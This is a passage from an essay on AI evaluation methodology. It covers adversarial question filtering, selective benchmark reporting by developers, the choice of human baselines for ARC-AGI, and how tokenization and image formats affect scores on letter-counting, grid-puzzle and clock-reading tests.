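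HLE's organisers did record the attempts, and about 19% of them stumped the models. But this is not the models' failure rate on expert questions, because contributors were trying to make the models fail and could revise a question and try again, while a single correct answer from any model was usually enough to reject a question.

A failure that other people can reproduce is still useful evidence. To find out how common it is, a tester can write many questions of the same kind and report the results on all of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of easy questions, does something similar. It has 544 prompts in groups of four, with each group developed from a single starting question. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose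 prompts that were simple and relatable and had "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would be surprising.

A question can meet all three criteria even if every model answers it correctly, so this selection is much milder than HLE's. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on single attempts, a success rate that could not be inferred from a collection of viral mistakes. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, although that share partly depends on how many prompts contained images. Google also opened the search to the public through a hackathon on model reliability, which Kelly (2026) announced alongside the test in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

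### Choosing which successes to report

Companies that build AI models decide which results to put in their announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks, or standard tests. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

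Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way, while others listed it under reasoning or acting as an agent. Anyone who built a capability profile from these announcements might therefore count LiveCodeBench scores as programming ability for one model and reasoning ability for another.

These figures do not prove that developers hid bad results. Some benchmarks suit only certain kinds of model, and Baack and colleagues left out technical papers and model cards, where developers may have published more. But readers often cannot tell why a result is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of two models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, with no reported score on the widely used science test GPQA Diamond. Their developers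 may not have run the test, or may have run it and not published the result.

Highlighted scores can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of a model's overall abilities. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the ARC series. Both are real achievements on tests designed to be hard for AI, but they don't show where the model is weak. Video demonstrations have a similar problem, because viewers rarely know how many attempts came before the one shown.

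A set of reported scores may come from several models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, the combined scores would not describe any model that people could use.

The effect of selecting tasks on J depends on whether the list contains successes, failures or both. Suppose a model's z-scores on nine tasks run from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5:

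| Tasks included | Average z-score | J |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0 | 1.29 |
| Best three | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Worst three | −1.5 | 0.41 |
| Best three and worst three | 0 | 1.55 |

An announcement that includes only the best three tasks makes the model look stronger and smoother than it is. A list of the worst three makes it look weaker, but just as smooth. Popular accounts of jaggedness usually set famous successes beside famous failures, which gives the right average but exaggerates the unevenness.

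### In defence of tests that are hard for AI

When every leading model scores above 90% on a test, the few remaining errors are a poor basis for comparing them, especially if some come from mistakes in the answer key. Questions that every model answers correctly cost money to run and reveal no differences. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) describes HLE's low initial scores as the point of the test. And a model that fails a sound question every time has a real limitation, however the tester found the question.

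Filtered tests can also track progress. The best HLE score rose from 13.4% to 55.5% in about a year and a half. Luck in the screening explains little of this, since no screening model scored above 8.0% on the finished test. Leaked answers could have contributed, but apart from that, the newer models can answer many questions that the older ones could not.

Comparisons between models are less reliable if one of them was used to select the questions. In the earlier calculation, the first model averaged 60% on the original set but would score 37.5% on the 400 filtered questions. A second model with the same original average, but with strengths and weaknesses unrelated to the first model's, would still be expected to score 60% on the filtered questions.

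HLE can therefore add examples of real limits to a capability profile and show whether newer models have overcome them. But it doesn't measure how often a model fails at academic questions in general, or show whether the model's weakest subject on HLE is its weakest overall. Phan and colleagues also caution that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

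### Tasks that are hard to grade

HLE's organisers could not properly grade answers to open-ended questions, so they excluded them and told reviewers to reject questions that asked for a proof or an explanation. This favours some subjects over others. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. Baack and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they combined HLE with four other popular tests of general knowledge, with about 30% of the questions coming from mathematics and the natural sciences and 3% from art and design.

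J excludes tasks that nobody tests. Suppose a model has a z-score of 1 on eight kinds of task with checkable answers and −1 on two kinds that are hard to grade. J is 0.8 across all ten, but 0 if the tester leaves out the two that are hard to grade. Untested tasks could also be hidden strengths, but weaknesses are probably more common because developers can most easily improve a model on tasks that a computer can grade.

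Testers can grade open-ended work, but it takes more effort. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes two tests in the firm's index. On HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, an AI grader only has to check whether each answer matches the key. AA-Briefcase has 91 office tasks, and its score combines marks for completing each task with comparisons of the quality of the analysis and presentation. These judgements can be wrong too, but leaving such tasks out amounts to assuming that the tested model is as good at them as at everything else.

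### Choosing the sample before running any model

A tester can avoid most of these problems by fixing the rules before any model takes the test. The tester first defines the full set of tasks that the profile should represent, such as every task in a catalogue of occupations, then divides it into groups and draws tasks at random from each. Experts agree on the correct answers without seeing any model's answers. Once the results are in, the tester does not drop a task because of how a model did, and checks the answer key as carefully where models succeeded as where they failed. The report includes every sampled task, even those that could not be graded. The German medical examinations come close to this standard because examiners wrote the questions to test students, not to stump AI.

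Researchers who sample tasks at random must still decide which tasks the profile should represent. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a test meant to track the best models should not sample occupations or industries according to their share of the economy. Their benchmark covers 11 fields in which they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design and finance, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Their selection rule is clear and suits their purpose, but the score does not measure how well AI does across the whole economy.

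A tester who filters questions can still recover an unbiased score by keeping a random sample of the rejected ones. In the example of 1,000 questions, the model's expected score in a fresh run is 75% on the 600 it first answered correctly and 37.5% on the 400 it missed. Weighting the two groups by their original sizes gives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 60%, the model's expected score before any filtering.

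## Choosing the humans to compare with

A z-score compares a model with people, so it depends on which people the tester recruits and the conditions they work under. For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, published human scores range from 60% to 100%. The 60% is an average, while the 100% pools the successes of many people. A model that scores 80% is therefore far ahead of people or far behind them, depending on which figure is used.

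### Five kinds of human baseline

Average adults are the obvious standard for claims about what people in general can do, and Morris and colleagues note that data on them may be easier to find. But average adults are a poor standard for specialist tasks, because if nearly all of them score zero on a set of physics problems, any model that solves a few reaches the clipping limit.

A tester can train people first, so that they do not fail merely because they misunderstood the instructions or the controls. The training should match what the model gets. Otherwise the side with more practice has an advantage, whether that is people who have practised on fifty similar questions and are compared with a model not trained on the format, or a model trained on thousands of such questions.

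Experts are the right comparison for work that experts do. Morris and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where it matters whether a model can match expert programmers. But "expert" can mean either a student who has entered a contest or a professional with decades of experience.

The best individual's score shows what one person can achieve, which is why matches against world champions mattered in chess and Go. But a single score has no standard deviation, so researchers have to use another group's to calculate a z-score. The best score also tends to rise as more people take the test.

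A panel score counts a task as solved if at least one member, or sometimes at least two, solved it. LeGris and colleagues treat this score as a measure of human competence because it shows whether people can solve the tasks at all. It is a good way to check that a test contains no impossible questions. But the panel's score may be higher than any one person could achieve. For example, ten specialists in different subjects could together score 100% on an exam that each of them would fail alone.

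The time allowed, the pay, the tools and the number of attempts can change all of these scores. LeGris and colleagues therefore describe their average as what a paid internet worker typically achieves at a given rate of pay, not as a universal estimate of human ability.

### ARC-AGI-1: 64% or 98%

The 64.2% in Morris and colleagues' worked example is the average score of the crowd workers whom LeGris and colleagues tested. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that two people scored much higher, 97% and 98%, on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which the designers kept hidden for competitions. The researchers regard scores above 97% as typical of people at the higher end of the intelligence range. The crowd workers did tasks from the public evaluation set, which has generally proved easier than the private one, so the difference between the two groups might have been even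 larger on the same tasks.

The crowd workers also had little financial reason to persist. They received $10 for five puzzles, plus $1 if they solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. Of the 946 people who started on the evaluation puzzles, 242 left before finishing. The average would be 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

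The number of attempts matters even more. Crowd workers averaged 47.8% with one attempt, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. AI systems get two attempts under the current ARC rules, so 60.2% is the fairer comparison. LeGris and colleagues also pooled the results and found that, for 97.8% of the evaluation tasks, at least one person had found the solution within two attempts, although only about ten people had tried each task. A score of about 98% can therefore come from one very able person or from the combined successes of ordinary people.

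ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, blurred this difference when it launched ARC-AGI-2. Its results table lists human scores of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, both labelled "at least 2 humans". A note adds that the ARC-AGI-1 figure comes from the public tasks and that all scores allow two attempts. The 98% could be the better individual's score, but that would be one person's result, and on private tasks. It could also be the crowd workers' 97.8%, rounded up, but a task counted towards that figure if even one person solved it, not the two specified in the label.

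The same table gives average human scores of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, but the 64.2% allowed three attempts. With two attempts, the averages are almost identical, at 60.2% and 60%. The tests may still differ in difficulty, because different people took them under different conditions. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to require more deliberate thought, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to complete an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

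Those times also depend on how researchers measure them. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2, about half the later figure. On the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, LeGris and colleagues' participants averaged 6 minutes and 39 seconds per attempt, far more than 30 seconds.

### ARC-AGI-2: 60% or 100%

To collect their own human data for ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues brought 407 people to a conference room for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task could enter the test only if at least two people solved it, or one part of it, within two attempts.

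ARC Prize's official benchmark page, *ARC-AGI-2*, gives only the resulting 100% as a measure of human performance. But the selection rule guarantees this figure. If the participants had been half as good at the puzzles, fewer tasks would have qualified, and the human score on them would still have been 100%.

Even without this selection, pooling can turn a modest average into a nearly perfect score. Suppose each person has a probability p of solving a task, and n people try it independently. The chance that at least two succeed is

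1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each person independently has a 60% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two people solve it is 36% with two people, 91% with five and 99.8% with ten, even though the people are equally able in all three cases.

The selection rule also inflates human scores on the hardest tasks, just as adversarial filtering lowers the scores of the models used as filters. If each person has a 10% chance of solving a task and ten people try it, the task has a 26% chance of being selected. When it is selected, an average of 23% of those ten people will have solved it, more than twice the true rate. The effect is negligible on tasks that half of people can solve.

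The published human figures for the two tests measure the following:

| Test | Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 47.8%, 60.2%, 64.2% | Average crowd worker with one, two or three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97%, 98% | Two individuals, each tested on the private tasks |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.8% | Tasks that at least one person solved within two attempts |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | Average in the launch table |
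| ARC-AGI-2 | 62% | Successful attempts on all candidate tasks, including rejected ones |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% | Successful attempts after task selection |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 75% | Success rate when results are grouped by task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part |

An AI system's score is usually the share of tasks that one system solves, so the comparable human figure is an average. This average may be even lower than 60% on the semi-private set, the hidden tasks that ARC Prize uses for its public leaderboard. According to a chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper, an average of about 4.8 people solved each task in this set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's summary of the paper, reports that an average of 9 or 10 people attempted each task. If nine people tried each task, the success rate was 53%. Together with the 60% in the launch table, this would put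 the comparable human score at 53% to 60%.

The lower end of that range is doubtful because fewer people may have tried each task. The paper records 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids (some tasks have more than one), or about 7.3 attempts per grid. If 4.8 out of 7.3 people succeeded, the rate was 66%. The public evaluation tasks in ARC Prize's data repository, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, have the same average. Chollet and colleagues state that they matched the average human accuracy of the evaluation sets to within one percentage point, so the semi-private average should be similar. An average between 60% and 66% fits the published data better than 53%.

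People could probably have done better under other conditions. Participants received $5 for every task they solved and had limited time, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a person viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so some skipped tasks probably count as failures.

The choice between an average and a pooled human score made little difference in May 2025, when the best AI systems that Chollet and colleagues list scored 3%, but it matters much more now. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. This is about 9 points below the pooled human score but at least 25 points above the average human score. Anyone who treats 100% as the typical human score would think the system still trails people, when it is well ahead of the average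 participant.

Pooling also raises AI scores. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team. A pooled human score should be compared with a pooled AI score like this one. For its newer test, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation gave people and AI systems the same information, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, but it again required that each task be beaten by at least two people.

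### Recalculating J with other people

In Morris and colleagues' example, Gemini 3 Pro's J (the spread of its z-scores) was 0.91. The example compares the model with competition entrants in mathematics but with crowd workers on the puzzles. The following calculations illustrate how much the choice of comparison group affects J, and are not estimates of the model's true jaggedness.

Suppose first that the tester uses ordinary adults for both tasks. Most adults would do so badly in the mathematics competition that the model's z-score would probably exceed the clipping limit of 3. If it counts as 3 and the puzzle score stays at 0.47, then

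J = (3 − 0.47) / 2 = 1.26

Now suppose that the tester keeps the competition entrants but compares the model with strong puzzle solvers, using 98% as their average and leaving the standard deviation at 22.8 points. The model's 75% on the puzzles then gives a z-score of (75 − 98) / 22.8 = −1.01, and

J = (2.29 + 1.01) / 2 = 1.65

The same changes affect the older Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| People in mathematics | People on the puzzles | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
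|---|---|---|---|
| Competition entrants | Crowd workers | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary adults | Crowd workers | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Competition entrants | Strong solvers | 2.24 | 1.65 |

In this example, both of the more consistent comparisons give a higher J than the mixed one. The mixed comparison produced false smoothness because its standard was demanding in mathematics, where the model was strong, and easier on the puzzles, where it was weak. With the opposite mixture, ordinary adults in mathematics and strong solvers on the puzzles, J for Gemini 3 Pro would be 2.00.

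The J of 1.65 is probably too low for a real group of strong solvers. Because scores must fall between 0% and 100%, a group that averages 98% can have a standard deviation of at most 14 points, which would require everyone to score either 0% or 100%. J would then be 1.97. With a more plausible standard deviation of 5 points, the puzzle z-score would hit the lower limit of −3 and J would be 2.64. An expert baseline therefore needs the experts' own standard deviation as well as their average.

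The number of attempts has a smaller effect. If the tester uses the crowd workers' two-attempt average of 60.2% and keeps the 22.8-point spread, J for Gemini 3 Pro falls from 0.91 to 0.82.

The choice of baseline affects the change in J between the two models less than it affects the level of J. In every row of the table, the newer model is smoother, by 0.6 to 0.75. Using strong puzzle solvers as the baseline lowers both models' puzzle z-scores by the same amount, so the change in J stays the same. Using ordinary adults as the baseline in mathematics puts both models' mathematics z-scores at the limit of 3, so the change in J reflects only the newer model's progress on the puzzles. A tester who keeps an imperfect baseline can therefore still learn something about the direction of change, provided that clipping does not hide much of it.

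### Experts without their usual tools

A model can also appear superhuman because a test deprives experts of resources they normally use. Doctors look up rare conditions, order further tests and consult colleagues. Suppose doctors working alone and from memory correctly diagnose an average of 50% of a set of difficult cases, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Another group, with access to reference books and colleagues, averages 70% with the same standard deviation. An AI system that scores 65% has a z-score of 1.5 against the first group and −0.5 against the second.

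In this hypothetical example, the comparison with unaided doctors shows whether the system outperforms doctors working from memory. A hospital deciding whether to replace its current way of diagnosing patients needs the comparison with doctors who have their usual resources. If the system can search the web and the doctors can't, the difference in their scores reflects both medical ability and access to information.

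The comparison also depends on which doctors are chosen. General practitioners see few rare diseases, so a set of unusual cases may put them at a disadvantage compared with specialists. Beating the average student in the German medical examinations does not show that a model would beat practising doctors.

### Keeping the baseline consistent

The choice of comparison group should depend on what the profile is for. A representative sample of adults suits a profile of general human abilities, while practising professionals suit a profile of how well AI could replace or assist skilled workers. The tester should then apply the same selection rule in every domain. The people can differ from one domain to the next, since no one is a professional at everything, but they should have a similar standing in their own fields.

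It can be reasonable to compare AI with ordinary adults on some tasks and with specialists on others. Nearly every adult has years of practice at recognising objects, so an average adult may already be an expert at it, while few adults have practised competition mathematics. But this does not justify the mixture in Morris and colleagues' example, because solving ARC puzzles is not an everyday skill.

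ARC experts are hard to identify by their background. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance on ARC-AGI-2 and people's occupation, technical experience, mathematical background or self-reported aptitude for puzzles. A tester could instead select people by their results, much as the mathematics competition admits students who did well in an earlier contest. People would attempt one set of puzzles, and those who did best would attempt a second set, which would provide the baseline. Their scores on the first set would overstate their ability, because some of them would have done well on it by luck.

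If no single kind of group suits the whole profile, the tester can calculate one J against ordinary adults and another against experts. Each is easier to interpret than a single J whose comparison group changes from task to task.

The test conditions and the way of summarising results also need to match. If the model's score is an average over single attempts, the human score should be too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to disclose much of what a reader needs to check this, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model, developers should justify the choice. A table that compared the pooled human score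 of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 with a single model's score would need such a justification. Where a human baseline is not feasible or appropriate, the standard asks developers to explain why and to offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

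## Tokens, images and grids: how the task reaches the model

Even with a well-chosen human baseline, people and models may not receive the same task. A person who reads "strawberry" sees ten letters, while a language model receives a few tokens, the chunks of text that it processes as single units. A person sees an ARC puzzle as coloured shapes, but most tests give the model rows of numbers. These differences can hide an ability that a model has, or let it succeed without the ability that the task is meant to test.

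### How words become tokens

Counting the r's in "strawberry" is the best-known example of an easy task that language models got wrong. Even the largest models used to answer two.

The usual explanation is tokenization. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each chunk with a number. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, 2026). The model receives three numbers, which don't show that the first chunk contains one r and the last contains two. It can learn this only from training text that happens to reveal the spelling. A person would have a similar problem counting the letters in a word they had heard but never seen written.

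A model also has to learn the same spelling many times, because capital letters, spaces and punctuation change a word's tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has 11 entries for "apple".

Rabe and colleagues tested the explanation by training two versions of a small language model on the same data in the same order. In one version, the internal code for each token also carried information about its letters. This version answered 27.4% of letter-counting questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the other, and was better at naming the letter in a given position (16.2% against 10.3%). Neither version could spell a word backwards. Missing spelling information is therefore one cause of the errors, but the model that had this information still got nearly three-quarters of the counting questions wrong.

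### Testing the explanation

Uzan and Pinter (2026) built *CharBench*, the largest test of letter skills, by sampling 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and turning them into four kinds of question. They tested seven models, all now old, whose tokenizers were open to inspection.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
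| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The famous question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks, counting a letter. This task may be easiest partly because its answers are easy to guess. Seven of the eight different letters in "strawberry" occur only once, so a program that always answered "1" would be right about those seven. Such guessing could explain why Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 71.7% at counting a letter but only 15.9% at finding its last position.

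Uzan and Pinter found little sign that the way a tokenizer splits a word affects errors in letter counting, although an effect would be expected if tokens hide letters. The correlation between the number of tokens in a word and a correct answer averaged only −0.05. The correlations were stronger for the true count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21), so models did worse when there was more to count.

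When locating a letter, however, GPT-4o made more errors if the letter was inside a long token, with correlations of about −0.25 for both the first and the last position. Token length predicted GPT-4o's errors on these tasks better than any other property Uzan and Pinter measured. For most of the other models, the letter's position or the length of the word was at least as good a predictor. Even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between right and wrong answers.

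These weak correlations don't rule out tokenization as a cause, because every word in the test reached the models as tokens. Comparing words split into two tokens with words split into three can't show what would happen if each letter were its own token. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to count a letter in random strings of a's and b's, and added separators to some strings so that each letter became one token.

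| Length of string | Answer | Ordinary tokens | One letter per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | Immediate | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 letters | After step-by-step reasoning | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters | Immediate | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 letters | After step-by-step reasoning | 2.0% | 56.1% |

Tokenization therefore matters a great deal, but mostly when the model can work through the count before answering. CharBench's prompt allowed only a number, with no working, so its scores probably understate how well the same models could count letters if they spelled the word out first.

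Tokenization can greatly change a capability profile. Suppose people score 95% on the shorter strings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ordinary tokens and step-by-step reasoning, the model's z-score is clipped to −3. With one letter per token, the model scores 96.8%, so its z-score is (96.8 − 95) / 5 = 0.36. If the profile has one other task, on which the model's z-score is 1, J is 2.00 with ordinary tokens and 0.32 with one letter per token.

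### Letter counts inside the model

A model can also work out information about letters and then fail to use it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with 1, 2 and 3 equally common as correct answers. The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The basic Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

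The researchers then looked for the correct count in the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. For each layer, Datta and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the letter count from that layer's activity. The probes applied at the end of the word were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, on words they had not been trained on. They could find the correct count even when the model then answered incorrectly.

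The information weakened between the word and the point where the model produces its answer, and the last layers then shifted probability toward the wrong answer. In one Qwen model, parts of the final two layers widened the gap in probability between the wrong answer and the right one by about 21 percentage points.

So the main obstacle for these models was not that tokens hid the letters. But a probe shows only that information is available, and it may combine clues about letters in a way that the model never does. The largest models in the study were also small by current standards, with 9 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Datta and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much larger models, but GPT-4o's 89.5% on CharBench suggests that it is at least less severe in them.

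### The famous question and its variants

By late 2025, leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly. Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from January 2026, which they regard as evidence that developers had trained models on this exact question. In November 2025, they had found variations that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still answered incorrectly. Gemini failed when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis.

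They report that such failures were easy to find, but a handful of chosen examples can't establish a failure rate, and developers have released several newer models since. The examples do show that a correct answer about "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters. A tester who wants to measure that ability needs many newly sampled words, including misspelled and invented ones.

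### Separating perception from reasoning

Pictures raise a similar problem. Many visual puzzles are supposed to test reasoning, but a model that misreads the picture will fail however well it reasons. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate the two with an experiment in two stages:

1. The model describes each picture in words, including its objects, colours and shapes. It sees only one picture at a time, so it cannot compare pictures and work out the rule.
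2. The model receives all the pictures again, together with its descriptions, and solves the puzzle.

The researchers compared the results with those of the same model when it had only the pictures.

| Test | Model | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC: small grid puzzles in the style of ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO: deciding whether a drawing fits a concept | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
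| ACRE: working out which objects activate a board | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, they also had the stronger model, GPT-4o, write the descriptions for the weaker one, LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5's score jumped to 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% GPT-4o achieved by itself. Most of the difference between the two models on this test therefore came from how well they read the pictures.

Wang and colleagues attribute all of the improvement in the table to better perception, which is probably too strong. Some of the gain may have come from writing the descriptions, which gives a model more text to work with, and from the instructions, which told it what to look for.

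For their second piece of evidence, they read the models' written reasoning to find where each failure began. They attributed about 80% of failures to perception errors, and 103 of 120 (86%) in the runs with pictures only. However, they classified each failure by its earliest mistake, so if a model misread a picture, the failure counted as one of perception even if the model would have missed the rule anyway.

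The descriptions revealed some of these hidden reasoning errors. Across the three tests, perception errors fell from 103 to 62, but reasoning errors rose from 17 to 34, so the models gave only 24 more correct answers. Perception was the main obstacle for these now-old models, but removing it would not have made them good at the puzzles. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed four out of five Mini-ARC tasks.

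### Grids as pictures and as numbers

With ARC-style grids, a tester can avoid the need for descriptions, because rows of numbers contain exactly the same information as the picture. Beger and colleagues used both formats in their ConceptARC study. The gap between o3's scores on text and on images was even larger without programming tools than with them:

| Model | Text | Images | Images, with tools |
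|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, scored 73%. Without tools, o3 scored 77.1% on text and 5.6% on images, and the models often got even the size of the grid wrong. With tools, o3 scored 75.6% on text and 29.2% on images. Its image score probably rose because it could run image-processing software. If o3 reasoned equally well in both formats once it had read a puzzle correctly, it read about 7% of the images well enough without tools (5.6 / 77.1) and 39% with them (29.2 / 75.6).

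The answer format may have widened the gap. The models had to write out the finished grid as numbers even when the puzzle was a picture, while people filled in the cells with an editing tool. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the picture puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%.

The text format has the opposite fault, because it can offer shortcuts. In one puzzle, the task was to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the rarest numbers, sort them and take the second smallest, which gave the right answer only because of which numbers happened to stand for which colours. Unintended or incorrect rules lay behind about 27% of correct text answers for both Gemini and o3, and about 19% for Claude. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models have adapted too closely to the standard numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Switching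 from images to text can therefore create a false peak while removing a false gap.

One way to detect shortcuts is to ask for more than a finished grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave models five further tasks for each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge which new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of the original puzzles. But the five models in the study, including two weaker ones, passed all five further tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

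Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. People would lose points in the same way, so a fair comparison needs human results on the same five tasks.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) kept the text format but enlarged the test. Their software generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and they reviewed every puzzle by hand. Each puzzle has ten test grids, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that works only some of the time. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

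So a puzzle with a single test grid can make a partial rule look like a complete one. But if the model had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles, far below the actual 23.2%. It seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for others.

The model's performance also varied by concept. It solved 83.3% of the grids about finding a centre, but only 33.3% of those about counting and 36.3% of those about whether things were the same or different. Poor vision cannot explain these differences, because the puzzles contained no pictures. The format may still have contributed, since the counting puzzles showed their answers as coloured stripes over the grid, an arrangement Mondorf and colleagues suspect is unfamiliar. Without human scores on the same puzzles, we cannot tell whether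 the differences are jaggedness or reflect what is hard for everyone.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations were similar for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. At the layer where this was clearest, the representations of two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than those of two with different operations in 73.4% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. This suggests that the model represents some operations in a general way across puzzles, although the researchers have not shown that it uses these representations to find its answers.

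### Reading clocks

Reading an analogue clock takes little reasoning once the solver has seen where the hands point, so it is a more direct test of perception. When Alek Safar launched the ClockBench test in September 2025, he gave 180 clock faces to 11 models and five people. The best model read 13.3% correctly and the people 89.1%. A year later, the best model scored 66.7%, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026), which narrowed the gap from 76 percentage points to 22. Five people are too few to give a reliable standard deviation, so neither of the models' scores can be converted into a reliable z-score.

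AI's scores for reading clocks vary widely with the model and the choice of clocks. Halfbuilt (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports 50% for GPT-5.4 and 8.9% for Claude. On ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a leaderboard with no model newer than Gemini 3 Pro, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and its reasoning version 14.4%. The Decoder pointed out when ClockBench appeared that GPT-4o had scored 54.8% a year earlier on a different set of clocks and gauges.

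*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisements usually show watches at that time. A test built from such pictures would produce a false peak, because models could score well without reading the clock, so the benchmark includes few clocks set to 10:10. The paper also reports correct answers that were lucky guesses. On an ammeter that showed 20 amps, GPT-5 answered 26, while the smaller GPT-5-Mini was plainly unsure and guessed 20.

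Models may misread clocks because they struggle with one small part of the task, extending the line of the hour hand out to the numbers. The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the label, but do badly when it stops short. On most clocks the hour hand ends well inside the ring of numbers. A tester could check whether this causes the errors by drawing the same clocks with longer hour hands.

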